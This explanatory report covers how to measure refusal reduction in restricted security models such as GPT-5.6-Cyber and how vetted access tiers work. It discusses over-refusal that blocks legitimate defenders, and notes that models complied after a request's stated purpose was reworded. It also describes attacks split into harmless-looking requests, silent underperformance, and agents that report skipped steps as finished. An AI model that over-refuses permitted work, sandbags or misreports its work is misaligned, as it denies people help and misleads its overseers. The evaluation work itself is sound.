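# Measuring Refusal Reduction in Dual-Use Security Models and Verifying Who Has Access

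## Security requests, refusals and restricted models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can read program code, find mistakes in it and write programs that exploit them. Both people who protect computer systems and people who break into them want this help, so developers make their public models decline much of the riskier security work. During 2026, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic built up a separate channel for customers they have vetted. These customers can get a model that declines fewer security requests, a more powerful model than the public gets, or both.

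A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend to allow. An *exploit* is code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability. In a *penetration test*, a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports the weak points. A *red team* attacks an organization as a real adversary would, with the organization's agreement, often to see whether the defenders notice.

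### The same words from a defender and an attacker

A dual-use security request is one whose answer could help either a defender or an attacker. Suppose a hospital engineer installs a patch for a published vulnerability in a web framework and wants to check that it works. A good way to do this is to run an exploit against an unpatched copy on an isolated machine, then confirm that the same exploit fails against the patched copy. So the engineer asks a model to write the exploit. An attacker looking for hospitals that haven't installed the patch could send an identical request, and a correct answer would help both of them equally.

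Much milder requests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to responsible patching or to a break-in. The word "my" doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who is asking and whether the owner of the code or the target has agreed, and neither can be established from the text alone.

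A developer that judges requests by their text alone must choose between refusing more defenders and helping more attackers. Anthropic chose caution for its public models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes their safeguards as conservative and as blocking "most cyber work", although anyone can still use these models to review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts. This caution also affects defenders. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for help reading the installation script of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that was searching for Claude Code's own files. Claude Code returned a policy block and a link to an application form. This is one person's account, with the prompt reconstructed from memory, but the request was clearly defensive.

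One answer is to give defenders offensive tools but confine those tools. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, so defenders must master offensive AI first. It proposes keeping the offensive agents inside audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice, and passing what they learn to agents that can only defend.

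OpenAI and Anthropic vet the customer instead. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, so a company can offer more capability when it has better evidence about who is asking. OpenAI recommends isolated environments for security work only as a best practice, so the arrangement depends heavily on vetting. But verifying a customer's identity does not prove their intent, and a thief who takes over an approved account inherits its permissions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as from misuse.

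### Three places where a request can stop

Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and a refusal that comes from this training is called a trained refusal. These refusals are often partial. A model asked for an exploit may instead offer a script that checks whether the vulnerable version is installed, which is still useful to the hospital engineer.

A system-level filter is a program, separate from the model, that screens requests or answers and can block them regardless of what the model would have said. It is usually a classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories such as "suspicious" and "harmless". A filter can also send a request to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page from early 2026, the filters around the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, which answered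 the user instead. According to AppSec Santa, Anthropic added filters that scan requests in real time when it released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026.

The last of the three is the account's permissions, which determine which model the account can reach and how strict the safeguards around that model are. Unlike the other two, permissions don't involve evaluating the request. Each level of permission is called an access tier.

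OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of all three in a case much like the hospital engineer's. The user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, along with a file documenting it. With an ordinary account, either the filter flags the conversation and displays a suggestion to apply for verified access, or the request reaches GPT-5.5, which declines and offers a version scanner and detection rules instead. With a verified account, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

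The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines this even for the verified account, and offers to plan a safe check of systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted version for customers with stronger verification, builds the tool and tests it on a local copy. OpenAI picked the example, so it shows how the layers work but not how often each one takes effect. The request names a live target and includes no sign that the target's owner has agreed, so the assurance that the work was authorized had to come from what OpenAI knew about the customer and from the rules the customer had accepted.

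### Which safeguards were on?

A refusal figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these layers were active during the test. In an invented example, a tester sends 100 exploit requests to a public model. The filter blocks 60, the model declines 35 of the remaining 40, and 5 get an answer. The tester then switches the filter off and sends the same 100 requests again. The model declines the same 35 as before and 55 of the 60 that the filter had blocked, so 10 get an answer. Removing the filter freed only 5 of the 60 requests it had blocked, because the model's training led it to decline the other 55.

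OpenAI's published figures follow this pattern. On the company's own set of advanced security requests, which covers subjects such as bypassing a login and chaining exploits together, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with the filter removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's training was therefore almost the only obstacle to these requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter also blocks legitimate defensive work, so removing it could make a large difference to defenders on less sensitive requests, which the model would answer if they reached it.

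Rerouting causes a different error. Someone testing GPT-5.3-Codex in February could have collected answers from GPT-5.2 and credited them to the newer model. OpenAI recorded the responding model in its request logs, so a careful tester could catch this, but a script that only counted refusals would miss it.

A model's behavior can also depend on the account using it. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model of September 2026, the company trained the model with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that it declines a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. This complicates measuring refusals from outside, because a tester who sends several hundred exploit requests from one account looks much like an attacker. OpenAI may flag the account, in which case the results would reflect the stricter boundary for high-risk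 users.

A usable refusal figure must therefore include the exact model, the state of the filter and the account tier. Readers can then tell whether the developer retrained the model, removed a filter or tested from a more trusted account.

### How restricted models appeared in 2026

AI models' hacking skills have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. These challenges are hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden string of text.

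On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman calling it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scale for dangerous capabilities. The same day, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives users who prove their identity fewer obstacles in security work. At this stage the program mainly offered a familiar model with looser safeguards. Research teams that wanted something more permissive could express interest in an invitation-only program.

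In April, Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to chosen organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. The program started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and Anthropic added 150 more organizations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

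OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14, which SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) puts a week after Mythos. The model is a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training to make it refuse fewer legitimate security requests. It could also analyze compiled software without the source code, which is often necessary when the software is malicious. With this release, OpenAI began loosening restrictions in the model's training as well as in the filter.

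GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 as a limited preview. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 across the board. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the full version of June 22 scores 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Because the name "GPT-5.5-Cyber" covers two rather different models, any result for it needs a date. The June model's results are also harder to interpret, because it differs from GPT-5.5 in both willingness and skill.

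On August 10 OpenAI sorted its offer into two tiers under the name Daybreak:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved defenders the general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, without the system-level filter on security requests.
- **Daybreak Red** gives approved customers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported the launch alongside complaints from many defenders about high refusal rates across the leading models. Researchers had also told OpenAI that they kept running into refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model the company had built to refuse less.

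On October 6, Anthropic reorganized its **Cyber Verification Program**, which gives verified security professionals its most capable models with fewer interruptions from its security safeguards. The program previously offered a single level of access and now has three, each with its own entry requirements: Defense Access for work such as malware analysis and incident response, Red Team Access for authorized attacks and exploit development, and Specialized Access for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into the Specialized tier, according to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page.

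The two companies' tiers work differently. A customer who moves from Daybreak Blue to Daybreak Red gets a differently trained model. According to the current help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every tier includes the same models, but Anthropic adjusts their safeguards by tier. The announcement promised "reduced blocking classifiers", which means a looser filter. The help page warns approved users that they may still encounter both model refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. Some activity is prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails) and anything with a stated malicious purpose.

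The latest model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it would go first to a small number of approved customers because its capabilities could be misused. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's High rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training the model to stay within authorized scope, meaning the systems and actions an owner has approved for a tester. With this training, the model itself helps enforce those limits, whereas earlier releases relied more on vetting and monitoring customers.

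Most of what the public knows about these releases comes from the companies that sell them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that every performance figure in the announcement came from OpenAI's own tests. The developer also approves the customers and holds the access records. A regulator, insurer or hospital affected by these releases still needs to find out how much less the restricted model refuses, and whether an outsider can confirm that only the intended people have access to it.

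## How a refusal rate is calculated

A refusal rate is the number of requests a model refuses divided by the number of requests the tester sends. The result depends on how the tester chooses requests, sorts them by risk, sets the model's configuration, collects the responses and labels them. Two careful testers can make different choices and report very different rates for the same model.

### Choosing the requests

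Early security tests of language models mainly measured how often a model would help an attacker. Meta released one such test, CyberSecEval, in December 2023, and the models tested complied with an average of 52% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A model can do well on this kind of test by refusing anything that mentions hacking.

Meta's follow-up, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), addressed this problem. It noted that many of the test requests could be innocent, since an administrator, for example, may want to scan a network for open ports. The paper therefore added a set of "borderline" requests, which sound malicious but are harmless, and defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused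 70%. CodeLlama-70B had done about as well as other leading models on the attack requests, so the older test alone would have made it look well calibrated.

Under this definition, a refusal counts only if the model declined for safety reasons, which a simple count can't establish. A model might decline because the user forgot to attach a file, so a tester has to read the refusals and remove those that have nothing to do with safety.

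Researchers have published many more test sets since then, mostly to measure refusal of malicious requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious coding requests, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Some newer collections spread a harmful goal over several turns of conversation or test agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable, because the collections contain different requests and their creators label the answers differently. None of the thirteen reports a standard statistic for how well its labelers agreed.

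Research on false refusals has also moved closer to real use. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a US competition. The competition made these requests legitimate, so the researchers didn't have to invent innocent-sounding prompts.

A refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test set. Young and Moody report that, in their unpublished benchmark, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but fewer requests to write the corresponding program. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If a model refuses 60% of explanation requests and 20% of programming requests, its overall refusal rate would be 52% on a test set with 80% explanation requests and 28% on one with 20%. Reporting a separate rate for each type of request avoids this problem.

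### Sorting requests by content

Before sending anything, the tester decides which requests are legitimate, which are dual-use and which the model should always refuse. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, offer a detailed method for this. The team, mostly from the AI security company Irregular, published it in February. It rates each request on five dimensions:

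| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None to full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with about ten years' experience |
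| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often defenders make such a request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

Requests about a private codebase show how the scale for contribution works. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for one of those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully. If the user also asks the model to find exposed targets and run the exploit against them, complying would automate most of the attack.

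Contribution and complexity together estimate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and the risk rating covers the damage a successful attack would cause. Benefit and frequency estimate what defenders lose if the model refuses. Complexity also affects this loss, because an expert answer lets a less experienced defender do work that would otherwise need a specialist.

The ratings can distinguish requests that older classifications group together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, fairly simple and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request as medium-risk and expert-level in complexity, and expected it to be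 infrequent.

The framework lets each developer choose thresholds and combine them into a policy. Under the strictest example policy, a model answers only when offensive risk is low and defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse to help improve the security settings of an organization's domain name system, because the experts rated that request medium-risk. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly be too restrictive.

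Raters must ignore what users say about their purpose. Linder and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily lie about purpose, and that nobody can reliably infer intent from a single request. They also found that current models give stated purpose too much weight. Three leading models refused a request to collect credentials from cloud storage and erase the logs, then complied when the same instructions had a different introduction.

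Rating requests only by their technical content gives the hospital engineer and the attacker the same rating, because that content doesn't include the owner's permission. Ignoring stated intent also discards admissions of bad intent, such as a user's announced plan to extort a hospital, which give the model a strong reason to refuse. These admissions are much better evidence than claims of good intent, since an attacker can easily claim to be a security researcher. Testing Anthropic's ban on work with a stated malicious purpose also requires taking such statements into account.

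Linder and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The framework rates each request alone, so an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests. It doesn't yet distinguish between explaining an action and carrying it out. Experts also disagreed on some ratings. Frequency was especially subjective because it depends on where the expert has worked. As a possible extension, the team suggests looser policies for verified users, whose accounts would supply some of the missing context.

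The best compromise for a refusal test is probably to rate the technical content of each request first and record the stated purpose and authorization separately. The tester can then vary either the content or the stated purpose and authorization while holding the other fixed, as matched-prompt studies do.

### Fixing the configuration

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, with three runs per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of the 117 runs and solved the puzzle in the other 11, a success rate of 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the success rate under the same model name was 87.2%.

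Kassianik and colleagues warn against crediting verification with the whole increase, because the runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed its systems in between. The model's score on a separate set of defensive investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period, which looser safeguards alone wouldn't explain.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, also affects refusals. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, an essay from the research organization TAIRC, reports that on the OR-Bench benchmark, a safety-oriented system prompt made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A tester should therefore use the system prompt that customers will use and publish it. The tester should also record the reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before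 answering.

The refusal rate also depends on the number of attempts, because models usually generate text with some randomness and the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at several levels of randomness. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received different labels on different attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, the label from a single attempt matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. The restricted security models are much larger, and most of the requests had nothing to do with hacking, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

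Testers also need a rule for combining repeated attempts at the same request. If a model answers a certain request 30% of the time and attempts are independent, a user who tries three times has about a 66% chance of getting an answer. Counting any success in three attempts will therefore give a higher completion rate than averaging the attempts. The higher rate is closer to what a persistent user can obtain, while the average describes a typical response. With either method, sending 200 requests five times each still provides evidence about only 200 requests.

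### Labeling the responses

Many responses fall between a full answer and a flat refusal. Suppose a model fully answers 150 of 200 requests, partly answers 30 and refuses 20. The completion rate is 75% if partial answers count as refusals and 90% if they count as completions. A partial answer leaves out something the user asked for, so the stricter count is a better measure of whether the restricted model does what users ask. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

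A safe substitute is harder to classify. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a success. For harmless requests, its Useful Safety Rate is the share that receive either a full answer or "safe partial compliance", in which the model engages with the request but avoids anything harmful. For harmful requests, it is the share that receive either a direct refusal or safe partial compliance. On the paper's set of harmless requests that look dangerous, safe partial compliance accounted for the whole difference between DeepSeek-R1's ordinary compliance rate of 87.53% and its Useful Safety Rate of 99.66%.

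This makes sense for a general chatbot, but it would hide much of what a restricted security model changes. If the hospital engineer asks for an exploit and receives a version scanner, the response may count as a success under the Useful Safety Rate, even though the engineer still can't confirm that the patch works. To measure the drop in refusals that a security customer would notice, evaluators have to label each response by whether it supplied what was requested.

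Silent underperformance is even harder to detect. A model may return code that looks complete but doesn't work, with no notice that anything was held back. The cause could be training that discourages the task or a lack of skill, and the text of the answer often won't show which. TAIRC's essay describes a related finding from the StrongREJECT benchmark: tests that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack overstated the danger, because many answers contained little useful information. Running the code in an isolated environment shows whether it works. Comparing the model with its own results on equally difficult but harmless tasks can then suggest whether skill was the problem. Neither check proves that the model held back, so a nonworking answer should get its own label instead of being counted as a refusal.

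Agents complicate the count because they can refuse partway through a task. An agent may spend an hour mapping a test network and then decline to exploit the flaw it has found. Kassianik and colleagues ended a run as soon as their software detected a refusal. They counted a refusal on the hacking puzzles only if the run failed, but on the defensive investigations they counted any refusal in the record, even if the agent eventually earned points. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% on the investigations despite refusing in 5 of 93 runs. It refused all 117 hacking puzzle runs before using any tools, so its 0% score there does not measure its skill.

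An agent test should therefore record the stage at which the agent stopped as well as the final outcome. It should list technical failures separately, since a lost connection is neither a refusal nor a completion. Unless someone checks the work, the record would still not show when an agent skips a step but reports the task as finished.

### From labels to rates

Once every response has a label, the calculations are short:

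- **Completion rate** = completed requests ÷ all requests sent
- **False refusal rate** = refused legitimate requests ÷ all legitimate requests
- **Refusal rate on should-refuse controls** = refused prohibited requests ÷ all prohibited requests
- **Absolute reduction in refusals** = old refusal rate − new refusal rate
- **Relative reduction in refusals** = (old refusal rate − new refusal rate) ÷ old refusal rate

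OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate is the percentage of requests in the company's own set that a model completes. If each response is labeled either completed or refused, the refusal rate is 100% minus the completion rate. The refusal rate is also the false refusal rate if every request in the set is legitimate. Treating a dual-use request as legitimate requires assuming that the user has permission to do the work.

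Absolute and relative reductions in refusal rate can give very different impressions. If a model's refusal rate falls from 40% to 10%, the absolute reduction is 30 percentage points and the relative reduction is 75%. A fall from 4% to 1% is also a 75% relative reduction, but the model completes only 3 more requests in every 100. The first change could also be reported as a 50% increase in the completion rate, from 60% to 90%. Any claim about a reduction should therefore include the refusal rates before and after the change.

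### Why completion rates need controls

Two hypothetical models each complete 180 of 200 permitted dual-use requests, or 90%. A tester also sends each model 50 clearly prohibited requests. Model A refuses 49, while Model B refuses 5 and answers the other 45, which is also 90%. Model B answers prohibited requests as often as permitted ones, so there is no sign that it distinguishes between them. The completion rate on dual-use requests couldn't show this difference because it was the same for both models.

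Real systems often show the same tradeoff. Among the 25 models compared in OR-Bench, those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.878 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both extremes among safeguards added to open models. Self-Defend cut the share of unsafe requests that Google's Gemma accepted from about 11% to zero, but Gemma then fully refused more than half of the safe requests that contained sensitive words. Self-Paraphrase caused few refusals of safe requests, but with it Meta's Llama accepted 31.5% of unsafe requests, up from 7.5%.

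The controls have to match the access tier, because writing an exploit may be prohibited on an ordinary account but routine for a verified red team. If criminal intent is explicit in every control, a crude keyword filter could pass the test, so the set also needs some difficult cases that resemble permitted work except for one disqualifying fact, such as a target whose owner has forbidden testing.

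### Random error

A completion rate measured on 200 requests estimates how often the model would complete similar requests. Evaluators usually report the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The simple textbook formula is unreliable when the sample is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model completes none of 50 prohibited requests, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could be higher.

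*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson interval as a better option for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for yes-or-no results. For an observed rate *p* and *n* requests, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 180 completions in 200 requests, the interval runs from about 85.1% to 93.4%. For the model that completed none of 50 prohibited requests, it runs from 0% to about 7.1%, so that model could still answer one prohibited request in fifteen.

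The interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were sampled. It assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, and a hand-picked set usually isn't. An interval from 85.1% to 93.4% on a developer's own requests doesn't guarantee that the refusal rate on a hospital's requests would fall in the same range.

### Correcting the judge's mistakes

The judge that decides whether a response is a refusal may be a person, another language model or a simple program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help", and all three make mistakes. Larsen had two language models label the same responses, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. The share of requests to Llama 3.1 8B that received inconsistent labels across attempts was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

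If a tester knows how often the judge errs, a standard correction is available. Statisticians have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It needs two numbers: the share of true completions that the judge detects, and the share of refusals that it miscounts as completions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The judge's count includes the true completions it detects and the refusals it miscounts, so:

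observed rate = detection rate × true rate + miscount rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − miscount rate) ÷ (detection rate − miscount rate)

Suppose the judge that counted 180 completions in 200 requests detects 95% of true completions and miscounts 3% of refusals as completions. The corrected completion rate is (0.90 − 0.03) ÷ (0.95 − 0.03), or 0.87 ÷ 0.92, which is about 94.6%. The model probably completed about 189 requests, of which the judge missed nine or ten. The correction raises the completion rate by less than five points, but it nearly halves the estimated refusal rate, from 10% to 5.4%.

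The tester estimates the judge's error rates by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of responses. Suppose this sample contains 100 true completions and 100 refusals. The formula from Lee and colleagues, which combines the uncertainty from this sample and the 200 test requests, gives an interval from about 88% to 100%. In this case, the judge's detection rate contributes about as much uncertainty as the requests do. Sending the model more requests would narrow the interval only so far. To narrow it further, the tester would also need people to label more true completions.

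Campbell and colleagues used a judge program that searched for typical refusal phrases, and its error was large. They checked 200 responses by hand, and the program's labels matched the human majority on 80% of them. The program labeled 50% as refusals, compared with 35% for the humans. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 35 of the 130 responses that people considered answers, about 27%, and missed 5 of the 70 refusals. One likely cause of the wrong flags is that the program searched for warnings such as "could be misused for", which can appear in a complete and useful answer.

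But that error rate can't apply to the whole study. A program that wrongly flags 27% of answers as refusals should produce a refusal rate of at least 27%, and this one produced a rate of 12.2% across all 2,390 conversations. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of answers in the full dataset than in the sample, so the sample's error rates can't be used to correct the overall result.

The same thing could happen when a tester compares a public model with a restricted one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that reusing a judge's error rates for a different model assumes the judge performs equally well on both. A public model may refuse in easily recognized stock phrases, while a security model trained to refuse less may leave out one step of a long answer. The tester should therefore have people check a sample from each model. The correction also becomes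 unstable if the judge is weak. With a detection rate of 60% and a miscount rate of 40%, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five points.

The correction is least useful for prohibited requests, where mistakes may matter most. If the judge finds no completions among 50 prohibited requests, the formula gives a true completion rate of about −3% with the error rates from the invented example, which is impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines model judges for customer transactions, concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without separate human checks. The simplest solution here is for a qualified person to read all 50 responses.

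## OpenAI's tests of its security models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10, 2026, along with results from the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, the test it built to measure how much less the new model refuses.

### The August results

According to OpenAI, the requests cover exploit-chain development, authentication bypass, privilege escalation and other advanced subjects. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities to get further into a system than any one of them would allow. Authentication bypass means getting in without a valid login, and privilege escalation means giving a limited account more control. Both penetration testers and criminals do all of this routinely.

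OpenAI reported four results. The last column below assumes that every request a model didn't complete was a refusal.

| Model and access | Completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filter, which raises Sol's completion rate by 0.5 percentage points. Switching to GPT-5.6-Cyber adds another 93 points. Together, the two changes reduce the refusal rate from 98.5% to 5.0%, a relative reduction of about 95%.

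The change is smaller for customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals on this set would fall from 42.7% to 5.0%, a relative cut of about 88%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber or the full June version, so the size of this improvement is less certain.

OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level. It notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and so uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI gives no results for lower levels, so a customer who chooses one to save time or money can't assume that the completion rate will stay at 95%.

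The filter made little difference to Sol because Sol's training already led it to decline nearly all of these requests. But OpenAI doesn't report how GPT-5.6-Cyber performs behind the ordinary filter, so readers can't separate the effect of retraining the new model from the effect of removing the filter. The filter might block most of the requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber would otherwise answer, in which case retraining the model without removing the filter would achieve little.

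### What the announcement omits

In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't report how many requests it used, how it chose them or who labeled the answers. It also gives no results for control requests that a model should refuse.

If each model answered each request once, the smallest test set that fits all four rounded percentages has 199 requests, with 3, 4, 114 and 189 completions. The real set could be larger, or smaller if OpenAI averaged several attempts at each request. With 199 requests, the gain from Daybreak Blue would be one extra completion, which could easily be chance. The 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber would have a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%, so the large gap between the models would remain.

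Labeling errors would also matter most when a model refuses or completes nearly every request. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for completions, a model that refuses everything will appear to complete 2% of requests. If the judge mistakes 5% of completions for refusals, a model that completes everything will appear to complete 95%. Errors of this size could account for all of Sol's completions or all of GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals, but not for the 93-point gap between the two models.

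The way OpenAI chose the requests could have a much larger effect. OpenAI says it created the test to measure how much GPT-5.6-Cyber reduces refusals. A natural way to build such a test is to collect requests that Sol refuses, but Sol would then score close to zero however it handles other security work. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept the test requests separate from GPT-5.6-Cyber's training examples. If the two sets overlap or closely resemble each other, the model may refuse new customer requests more often than it did requests in the test.

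One of OpenAI's published example requests shows why controls are necessary. The request is for a Mac program, with complete source code, that bypasses the system's password protections and decrypts cookies stored by Chrome. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so someone who steals them may be able to take over an account without its password. A red team might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could reach. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both configurations of Sol declined.

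The request doesn't mention a client, a test machine or anyone's permission, so only OpenAI's vetting of the customer could suggest that the work was authorized. OpenAI may intend Daybreak Red to work this way. But a model that had lost all its refusals would also have answered, and neither this example nor the 95% figure shows which requests GPT-5.6-Cyber still declines.

OpenAI promised to publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date", with further evaluations. A system card is a developer's technical report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The card would need to describe the request set and the labeling method, and report the same model's refusal rate on prohibited requests, for the refusal result to be useful to outsiders.

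### Hard cases and ordinary defensive work

Sol's completion rate was 1.5% probably because the test set consists of requests near or beyond the limit of what it will do. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and lists secure code review, malware analysis, incident response and patch validation among its uses. It would make little sense to recommend a model for these jobs if it refused 98% of them.

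How much a customer gains from GPT-5.6-Cyber depends on how often they make advanced security requests. In a hypothetical example, both models complete 97% of routine requests, but GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of advanced ones and the other model completes 2%, as in OpenAI's test. For a hospital security team whose requests are 98% routine, the overall completion rate would rise from about 95% to 97% with GPT-5.6-Cyber. For a red team whose requests are 60% advanced, it would rise from 40% to about 96%. The hospital team might not notice the difference, but the red team would find it very hard to work without the specialized model.

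The effect of removing the filter also depends on the requests. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, Sol solved far more hacking puzzles after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although verification may not explain the whole increase. On OpenAI's request set, moving to Daybreak Blue added only half a point. These results are compatible if the filter blocks many requests that Sol would answer, while OpenAI's set consists mainly of requests that Sol declines even without the filter.

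OpenAI already has a method that could measure refusals in more typical work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a "deployment simulation," for which OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a new final answer to each conversation, and an automated system labeled these answers for disallowed content. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would violate its harassment policy.

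The same procedure could estimate a false refusal rate for security work. OpenAI would need to select security conversations, label each new answer as a completion or a refusal, and have experts check which requests were legitimate. The sample would leave out security teams that keep their data private. It would also miss refusals partway through an agent's task, because the simulation replaces only the last answer. Even so, the result would reflect defenders' daily experience much better than results from a set of hard cases.

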